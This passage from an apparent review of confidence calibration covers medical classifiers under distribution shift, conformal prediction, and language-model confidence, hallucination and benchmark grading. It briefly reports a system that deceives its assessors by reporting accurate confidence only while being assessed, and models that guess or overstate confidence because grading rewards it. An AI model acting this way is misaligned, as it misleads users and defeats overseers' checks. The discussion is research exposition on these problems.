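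Temperature scaling raised the average confidence of the wrong answers in all four settings, while the ECE hardly changed. The agreement between the settings is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the fitted temperatures are below 1, and with two possible answers a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The temperatures are below 1 because the networks had been underconfident on the CheXpert images. The same temperatures would have raised confidence on errors at the first hospital too.

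A clinic that adjusted its referral threshold to match would still refer the same patients. The harm is to a clinic that keeps its old threshold, or to a doctor who reads "76%" next to a wrong diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting average confidence on wrong answers alongside ECE, since ECE did not reflect the increase. But that measure also rises when a developer corrects an underconfident system, so it cannot replace ECE.

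The temperature was fitted to only 202 images. Zhang and colleagues put the rate of collapsed lung in CheXpert at 3.5%. If that rate applies to these images, the fit included about seven cases of the disease.

Changing hospitals affected the uncorrected ResNet's calibration far more than the temperature did. For fluid, its ECE rose from 10.0% on CheXpert to 18.1% on the new images. For collapsed lung, it fell from 8.0% to 2.2%, probably because the condition was more common in the second collection, which happened to offset the network's underconfidence. The ECE at the first hospital was therefore a poor guide to the ECE at the second. The study covers only two hospital collections and two conditions, so it cannot show how often calibration improves or worsens when a model moves between hospitals.

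### Labels from the new hospital

The most direct remedy is to collect cases at the new hospital, establish the true diagnoses and refit the correction. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses this kind of calibration as the reference that other methods should approach. Refitting assumes that the labelled patients represent the ones the system will see next.

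A deployer can check this by holding back some of the labelled cases and repeating the exercise every few months. Out of 200 answers given at 98% confidence, a calibrated system should get about 4 wrong, and a system that is right only 95% of the time would get about 10 wrong. With 20 answers, the expected errors are 0.4 and 1, which are too close to tell apart. The sample also has to be random. Hospitals usually confirm a diagnosis only for patients they already suspect of having the disease, and a classifier recalibrated on those patients could be badly wrong about everyone else.

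### Corrections without labels

Labels take time and money, so researchers have looked for corrections that need only the new, unlabelled scans. All of them must assume that something stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, wrote that the task is impossible without such an assumption. Their method assumes label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before, as with the two clinics. This assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak of pneumonia produces more cases without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

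The method estimates how common the disease is from the classifier's own answers. Suppose that, on the original data, a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. At the new clinic it flags 14% of all patients. If a share q of them is ill, then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14,

which gives q = 0.05. The clinic can then use the 5% to turn a score of 90% into 32%. No step requires a labelled patient from the new clinic. But a new scanner that made the classifier flag 14% of healthy patients would produce the same 14% even if nobody were ill, and the calculation would still return 5%. Comparing the estimate with medical records or disease statistics would catch some such mistakes. Whether the disease looks the same on the new scanner is something the deployer can settle only with labelled scans.

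The other common assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each particular input has the same chance of belonging to each class. Pampari and Ermon used it to fit a temperature for data without labels. They reweight the labelled cases from the old setting, as in the example of the blurred photographs, and choose the temperature that minimises the weighted penalty. To estimate the weights, they train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tested the method on a network that was trained on one collection of handwritten digits and correctly classified about 70% of the digits in another. Ordinary temperature scaling left the network poorly calibrated on the second collection. The weighted version worked almost as well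 as calibrating with that collection's labels.

Nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, as Amodei's group objected in 2016. A deployer can check a second requirement, that the old data contain examples of everything in the new data. If the second classifier separates the two almost perfectly, that suggests the requirement is not met. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that these methods perform poorly when the weights are large.

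The two assumptions can lead to very different corrections for the same patient. If the classifier's 90% was the exact chance of disease given the scan, that chance is still 90% at the new clinic under covariate shift, but 32% under label shift. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which seldom means pneumonia in normal times but does much more often during an epidemic. A developer who assumed covariate shift would keep using the probability from normal times. Knowing what caused the change can help in choosing between the assumptions, but the unlabelled scans alone may be consistent with both.

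### Training across several hospitals

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposed using calibration to find out what a classifier relies on. Suppose that patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another. If the hospitals have equal numbers of these patients, the score is perfectly calibrated for the two combined, but it is too high in the first hospital and too low in the second. The classifier may be relying on something local, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. A classifier that is calibrated in each hospital separately is less likely to rely on such features, so it is more likely to work in a third.

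Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of a local feature in a small number of heat maps. When their DenseNet predicted a collapsed lung with high confidence, the image region that influenced it most was usually the upper right lung, in 15 of 18 correct answers and all 8 false alarms. They suspect that the model had learnt where collapsed lungs tend to appear in CheXpert, where tubes inserted on the right side cause many of them.

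Wald and colleagues proved their claim for linear classifiers and normally distributed data. If a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many hospitals as there are unreliable features, and the hospitals differ enough from one another, it must ignore all the unreliable features and will be calibrated in every other hospital of the same kind. With ten unreliable features, that takes at least 21 hospitals. In this version of the theorem, the share of ill patients is the same everywhere, so it does not cover the two clinics. Wald and colleagues call their theory a motivation, not a full justification, for using the method on real networks.

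In their experiments, adding a penalty for miscalibration in each training hospital raised a network's accuracy at spotting tumour tissue in images from an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. The main results do not include calibration in the new places, so they offer only indirect support for trusting a confidence score there. A developer can check calibration in each hospital that supplied data, and can leave one out of training to test the network on an unseen hospital. But until the next hospital provides labelled cases, the developer can only assume that it differs from these hospitals in the same ways they differ from each other.

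### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A developer can add a separate detector that triggers a fallback when an input looks unlike the training data, rather than correcting the confidence. Leibig and colleagues added such a detector to distinguish ordinary photographs from retinal images. Hein and colleagues instead trained the network itself on noise images as well as real ones. They penalised any confident answer about the noise, including the most confident answer they could find among slightly altered versions of each noise image. This reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same.

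An approach like this assumes that the developer can produce inputs that certainly lie outside the real data, which is easy with noise. Using it as a safety measure also assumes that unfamiliar inputs in service will trigger the same response, and that these are the inputs the system gets wrong. A deployer can count false alarms on ordinary data without labels, but missed alarms are harder to count because the test includes only the kinds of strange input that someone thought to collect. A detector that examines one scan at a time would also raise no alarm at the screening clinic, where each scan looks normal and only the proportion of ill patients has changed.

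Unfamiliar images can also help set the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, and fitted the temperature to the mixture. This improved calibration under natural shifts for single networks, even on medical tasks unrelated to textures, but often worsened it for ensembles. The method lowers the model's confidence by an amount that may not suit a new hospital, and only labelled cases from that hospital can show whether it does.

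### Conformal prediction under shift

The guarantee for conformal prediction's lists of classes, in its basic form, also requires calibration cases and future cases to come from the same distribution. Suppose a method's lists contain the right answer for 98% of healthy patients and 82% of ill ones. Where half the patients are ill, the average is 90%, which meets the 90% guarantee. At a specialist clinic where 90% are ill, the average is 83.6%.

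Weighted versions can restore the guarantee if the deployer knows how the population has changed. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026), for example, assumes that each class looks the same as before, that the old data include every class in the new data, and that the deployer knows how class frequencies have shifted. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) relaxes the last requirement by covering a set of possible changes in the inputs, and notes that earlier methods handled only one. The deployer must still trust that the relation between inputs and diagnoses is unchanged.

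*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a hospital's scans carry no information about the diagnosis and all ten possible diagnoses are equally likely, its lists must contain nine diagnoses on average to include the right one 90% of the time. A method with no labelled cases from the new hospital, and no assumption linking it to the old one, cannot rule this out. If it guarantees 90% at every possible hospital, it must be able to return lists that are nearly useless.

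A developer who wants shorter lists must therefore either justify an assumption about how the data have changed or obtain labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that deployers always state which kind of change they assume. Where they cannot verify that assumption, unlabelled scans can show that the inputs have changed, but only an audit of labelled local cases can show how often the lists contain the right answer for each disease.

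## 2020 to 2022: From classifiers to language models

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers extended the safety argument for calibrated confidence from classifiers to language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. A hospital can audit a classifier because each scan has a true diagnosis and the classifier chooses from a short list. A language model takes questions on any subject and answers in its own wording, so it has no fixed list of classes among which to divide its probability. Some of the researchers had made the safety argument before. Amodei and Olah, who worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, later studied language models at the AI company Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, helped write a new research agenda.

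### Two research agendas

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. One is "calibrated confidence reports". They cited existing work on classifiers, including papers by Guo and colleagues and by Kendall and Gal, and proposed uses similar to fallback and deferral. A powerful system could shut down or act conservatively when it has low confidence that its decisions match what humans want, and low confidence in its own performance could trigger more human oversight.

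Critch and Krueger also proposed a use that the driving and medical papers had not considered: before releasing a powerful system, a developer could ask for a calibrated probability that it is safe to release. The definition of calibration gives little help here, because it concerns many cases with the same stated probability. Critch and Krueger illustrate the difficulty with two investment sellers. Bob claims that his investments have over a 95% chance of doubling in value, but only 65% of them have doubled, so the buyer discounts his claims. Charlie claims 99% but has no record, so the buyer can only examine his reasons, which turn out to be poor. A developer releasing the first system of its kind would likewise have no record against which to check the stated probability.

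Critch and Krueger doubted that perfect calibration is achievable, since every model rests on some wrong assumptions. They also warned that calibrated safety reports might be fundamentally harder to produce for a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. Temperature scaling and audits rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A deceptive system could report accurate confidence during an assessment and inaccurate confidence afterwards, and collecting more data during the assessment would not reveal this. Critch and Krueger suggested that other transparency techniques might detect such planning.

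*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts calibration under "monitoring", the part of its agenda on helping human operators spot hazards. Operators have to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and those who cannot tell may defer too much and cede control. The agenda separately lists detectors for unusual inputs, which can trigger a fail-safe and flag a case for a person. Researchers in 2016 had often asked for calibrated confidence and these alarms together.

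Hendrycks and colleagues thought the harder problem was calibration on data unlike the training data. They suggested that future systems state their uncertainty in words, for example by saying that event A has a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. A monitor who thinks B has a 40% chance can then give A a 39% chance, and raise it to 60% on learning that B has occurred. They also proposed teaching models to attach calibrated confidence to the sentences and paragraphs they write, which first requires deciding what the probability refers to.

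### Three kinds of confidence in one answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, used the question "What is 952 − 55?" to explain the ways to express a model's confidence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answers 897. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token.

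| Kind of confidence | What the number describes | How to get it for the answer 897 |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | How likely the model is to write exactly this text | Read off the probability of the tokens in "897" |
| Probability of truth | How likely the model rates the answer to be right | Show the model its answer, ask "true or false", and read off the probability of "True" |
| Verbalized confidence | Whatever degree of certainty the model writes down | Ask for a confidence and read the reply, such as "61%" or "medium" |

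String probability is the closest equivalent of a classifier's softmax confidence, but it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to "897", 40% to other ways of writing the same number and 10% to wrong answers. The string probability of "897" is 50%, although the model gives the right answer a total probability of 90%. The problem is worse when a question has many right answers. There are 46 prime numbers below 208, so a model asked to name one could choose evenly among them and always be right, yet give each answer a probability of about 2%.

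The probability of truth avoids this problem because the model judges a single proposed answer. Verbalized confidence avoids it too, and it works with any system that produces text, even if users cannot see the system's internal probabilities. However, a model generates a stated "61%" in the same way as any other text. If it has learnt to imitate human writing, it may state the confidence a person would have, even though its abilities differ from a person's. Lin and colleagues noted that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than them on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7.

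Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* whether the string probabilities of three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They then tried several corrections. Adding up the probabilities of different paraphrases of an answer improved calibration, but Lin and colleagues pointed out that this cannot work when nobody can list all the right answers.

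### Declining questions from another source

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, applied the reject option to a system that answers questions by selecting a span of a given passage. Its confidence was still a softmax probability over a list of candidates, so it falls between a classifier and a model that writes freely. They trained it on one collection of questions, SQuAD, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and each of five other collections. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others. Declining every question from outside SQuAD would have lost many correct answers.

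At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of the system's answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of its answers to the others. Any threshold accepts both groups or neither, although a useful ranking would put the SQuAD answers first. If all the questions came from one source, the miscalibration might not affect the ranking at all, but in the mixture it does, because the confidence is too low for SQuAD questions and too high for the others. Poor calibration can therefore make errors harder to detect when its size varies between kinds of question.

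Their remedy was a "calibrator", a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a second collection, always a different one from the collection used in the test. The table shows the largest share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right, averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

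| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, with the second collection added to the system's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped most when the second collection resembled the test collection, such as when both used snippets from the web. It closed less than half of the gap to a perfect ranking. A deployed system would do somewhat worse than the results in the table, because finding the threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy requires the correct answers.

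Kamath and colleagues also found that their scoring sometimes marked acceptable answers wrong, a problem that classifiers with fixed labels mostly avoid. For one pairing of datasets, they read 100 answers that the calibrator had rated highly but the scoring had marked wrong. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the expected wording. Any measure of calibration for free text depends on a person or program correctly deciding which answers are right.

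### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could learn to write down calibrated confidence. They used arithmetic, since GPT-3's strengths there are so unlike a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not work. They created 21 kinds of task and divided them further by the size and format of the numbers. The training went as follows:

1. For each type of question, GPT-3 answered 100 examples.
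2. The share it got right became the target confidence for all 100. If it got 30% of a type right, the target was "30%", even for an easy example that it answered correctly.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 questions with its own answers and these targets, all involving addition or subtraction.

They then tested it on two new groups of questions, one on multiplication and division and the other on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types in the second group was 65%, compared with 21% in training, so to stay calibrated it had to state higher confidence than it usually had before. The table gives the calibration gap, which is the ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin, and the squared error, which also depends on how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both are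 percentages, and lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Several answers: gap | Several answers: squared error | Multiply and divide: gap | Multiply and divide: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-3 after training | 16.4 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| String probability, no training | 33.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of truth after training | 38.4 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
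| Same number for every question | 31.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several correct answers, where string probability is at an inherent disadvantage. On multiplication and division, it had the largest calibration gap, and its squared error was no better than that of giving every question the same confidence, chosen on the training questions. Lin and colleagues concluded that the trained model "remains moderately calibrated" when the data change, which the first result supports better than the second.

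Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had simply learnt to state lower confidence on sums with long numbers. They fitted a simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and compared it with GPT-3's stated confidence. On questions with several answers the two were nearly equal, with squared errors of 29.7 and 29.0. On multiplication and division GPT-3 did better, with 12.7 against 17.7. GPT-3's figures here differ from those in the table above, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. They found more support for the idea that GPT-3 already had some internal signal of its own reliability. Putting 50 examples in the prompt, with no further training, made its stated confidence almost as well calibrated as training on thousands did.

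### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, beginning with multiple-choice questions. When the models saw lettered options and only had to choose a letter, the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. Because each answer was a single token, the model's probability was not split among different wordings of the same answer.

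Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer in full. It also worsened when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The model's ability to compare the listed options didn't mean it could recognise when all of them were wrong, and recognising that is closer to what a safety measure needs. Asking whether one proposed answer was true or false worked better, although the largest model was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

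Kadavath and colleagues then asked the model the true-or-false question about answers it had written itself, and called the resulting probability P(True). They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, computer programs and story completion. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated, but it improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones, so a model probably has the most trouble detecting the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself.

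P(True) can only be estimated for a proposed answer, so the researchers also trained the models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and trained an extra output on the network to predict the share that were right. The table shows how the largest model did after training only on trivia, and after training on every task except the word problems. The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest. The Brier score is the average squared error, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

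| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, which it had not been trained on, it ranked questions very well but its probabilities were far off. On stories it gave low values to nearly everything and scored much worse than a constant 50%. Its values were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks, whereas classifiers had mostly been too confident on distorted photographs. A version trained on more tasks, but still not on word problems, was overconfident on them where the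 trivia-only version had been underconfident. A developer could not have predicted the direction or size of the error from the trivia results.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. It is less clear whether P(IK) measures self-knowledge, since it could reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers trained two models of the same size on different text and compared them on questions that only one of them got right. On average, each model's P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other model got right, which suggests that P(IK) mostly reflected general difficulty.

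Nearly all these results come from models trained only to imitate text. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained further on human ratings of their answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their calibration looked very poor, because RLHF pushes a model towards the answers that earn the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions, but the researchers warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. The assistants that came into wide use from 2023 had much more of this training, and many now carry out long tasks with software tools, where there may be no single answer to attach a probability to. The 2022 figures therefore do not show how well calibrated current systems are.

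### Calibration as part of honesty

While these experiments were under way, calibration also came to be treated as part of honesty. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that an honest assistant should give accurate information and be calibrated. Imitating the replies of a "seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough, they added, because the assistant must be honest about its own abilities and knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues also listed calibration as an aspect of honesty, alongside truthfulness, self-knowledge, explainability and not deceiving people.

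Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defined truthfulness and honesty more narrowly in *Truthful AI* (2021). They called a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. They preferred truthfulness as a standard because it can be checked without establishing what an AI system believes. Calibration doesn't fit neatly under either definition, because a statement of 80% confidence describes the speaker but is tested against how often the answers are right.

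Lin and colleagues acknowledged that a model could be calibrated and still dishonest, by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. Suppose a model's internal signals give 100 answers a 95% chance of being correct and another 100 a 65% chance, and these estimates are accurate. If the model states 80% confidence for all 200, it will be right on 160 of them, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated even though it misreports its internal estimate every time. A model can also be honest but poorly calibrated, as when it reports its internal estimate of 90% for answers that are right 70% of the time.

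This aim differs from the one in the car and the clinic, where engineers wanted a number that would trigger an action. An honest assistant tells its user how sure it is and leaves the next step to the user, who may have no doctor at hand and may not know whether 80% is good enough. Askell and colleagues made a similar distinction. They wrote that they had not chosen their three criteria with security in mind, and they treated the wish for systems that "fail both securely and loudly" as a separate matter. Varshney's reject option belongs with that wish for secure failure.

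Lin and colleagues hoped that honesty, unlike a handover, would also lead a model with a harmful internal aim to tell people about it, so that they could act. Testing calibration on questions with known answers cannot show that a model would do this. Kadavath and colleagues said that their work did not address systems that learn to deceive, for instance to win better ratings from people, and that deliberate deception would undo the trends they had found. Critch and Krueger had raised the same possibility two years earlier about reports on whether a system is safe.

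## 2023 to 2026: Calibration claims for deployed language models and agents

Kadavath and colleagues suspected in 2022 that training a model on human ratings could harm its calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a clear example. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. Before post-training, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant, these probabilities generally matched how often the letters were correct. After post-training, they matched much less closely.

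The evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams for one benchmark, and OpenAI did not explain the cause. On the exams used elsewhere in the report, the model answered multiple-choice questions equally well on average before and after post-training, so post-training seems to have worsened calibration without making the answers worse. Skipping post-training to preserve calibration would have meant losing its large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

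*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

### What post-training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same loss in six open-weight models, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested each model on MMLU before and after post-training, and the post-trained version with and without the chat format that assistants normally use. The table shows averages over the six models. The ECE here is computed over the probabilities of all four options, so it is not comparable with the figures for image classifiers in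 earlier sections.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 6.2% |
| After post-training, no chat format | 71.8% | 19.3% |
| After post-training, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0% |

Accuracy rose and calibration fell in all six. Most of the loss in calibration came from post-training itself, and a little came from the chat format.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for this loss of calibration. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the problem to raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a second explanation, "preference collapse", in which the model learns to put nearly all its probability on the preferred answer. If 70% of raters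 prefer answer A, for example, a model that always gives A will please the most raters, but its 100% probability doesn't match their 70% preference. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggested that training models to make up fewer facts makes them less calibrated. These explanations are compatible, and the GPT-4 report tests none of them.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how likely a given answer was to be right, changing only who appeared to have given it. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the wording, when the answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than in the user's. Moving it to the user's part is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. But the researchers asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything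 that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the calibration error. In ordinary use a model mostly judges the answer it has chosen, which in this test was right about 73% of the time.

When they asked the smaller Gemma model, before post-training, whether each option was true, its ECE was only 2.1%, but its squared error was 0.188. Giving every option a probability of 25% would have produced an ECE of zero and a squared error of 0.1875, so the model's low ECE came from probabilities that barely distinguished right options from wrong ones.

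### Why a calibrated model can invent facts

In 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an explanation of why assistants make confident false statements, known as hallucinations. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the text it is given. Suppose the text never mentions a certain person's birthday. A model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. It could write "I don't know" instead, but people who write about a birthday usually know it, so the model would no longer match the text it learnt from.

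Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The bound assumes that birthdays follow no pattern and that the model is weakly calibrated, meaning that it places about as much total probability as the training text does on a certain set of likely responses. Low expected calibration error on exam answers is a different and stronger property.

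They did not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move an assistant towards this behavior, and the second half of the argument addresses why it often does not.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

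p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which is never below the 0 it would get for declining. Guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that guesses on thousands of such questions will rank above an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a reply that contained an invention.

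Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. This is Chow's reject rule from the 1950s written as an exam instruction.

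Kalai and colleagues call the behaviour that such grading rewards "behavioral calibration". The model doesn't have to state a probability, only to answer when its chance of being right is above the target. An auditor can check this by repeating the test with different targets. This avoids adding up probabilities over every possible wording of an answer, which was a problem in earlier work on free text. They want the targets added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a few separate tests of hallucination would have little influence. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

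### Objections to the grading argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument but finds it stronger for some benchmarks than for others. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing beats declining even for a model that knows nothing. On a math problem with a numerical answer, a random guess earns almost nothing, so answering helps little unless the model has some idea of the solution.

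A second difficulty is that a model can give the same false answer out of ignorance or because grading rewards guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. If a model has some internal sign that a reference is doubtful and writes it anyway, changing the grading should help. But if nothing in the model distinguishes invented references from real ones, penalizing errors can only make it withhold real references along with invented ones.

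The argument also needs a link between benchmarks and training. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI conceded that evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly, because developers build models to score well on them. Vempala (2025), a co-author, argued more strongly in a talk that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error and so destroys calibration. The published analysis shows that such a penalty would favour guessing, but not how much of the loss of calibration seen in GPT-4 it explains.

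There is some direct evidence that training rewards affect whether models answer or decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward set the balance between answering and declining, much as a threshold does for a classifier with a reject option.

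Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude. A wrong birthday gets the same penalty as a wrong drug dose, and a biography with one false date counts as wrong. A single target of 75% would therefore suit some questions much better than others. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm in each use, but they consider that impractical.

### Stated aims and measured results

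Developers have included calibration in the published specifications that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, says they should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. These documents set aims and don't show how often the models meet them.

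OpenAI's announcement gives measurements for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. This is the effect Kalai and colleagues describe. The newer model is better for a user who can look things up elsewhere.

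Even so, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong. If SimpleQA deducted one point for each error, the penalty for a 50% confidence target, the newer model would score 22 − 26 = −4 over 100 questions and the older one 24 − 75 = −51. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both models. The models were not instructed to use such a target, and might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

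The table shows whether the models answered, but not how confident they were. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, who created SimpleQA, also asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and found that the models consistently overstated their chance of being right.

According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark correctly, the highest score yet, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, calculates that rate over only the questions a model fails to get right, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to somewhat under 39% of all questions. The same calculation on SimpleQA gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini, though results from different benchmarks don't provide a ranking of the models.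 If the blog's account is accurate, GPT-5.5 seldom declined a question it could not answer.

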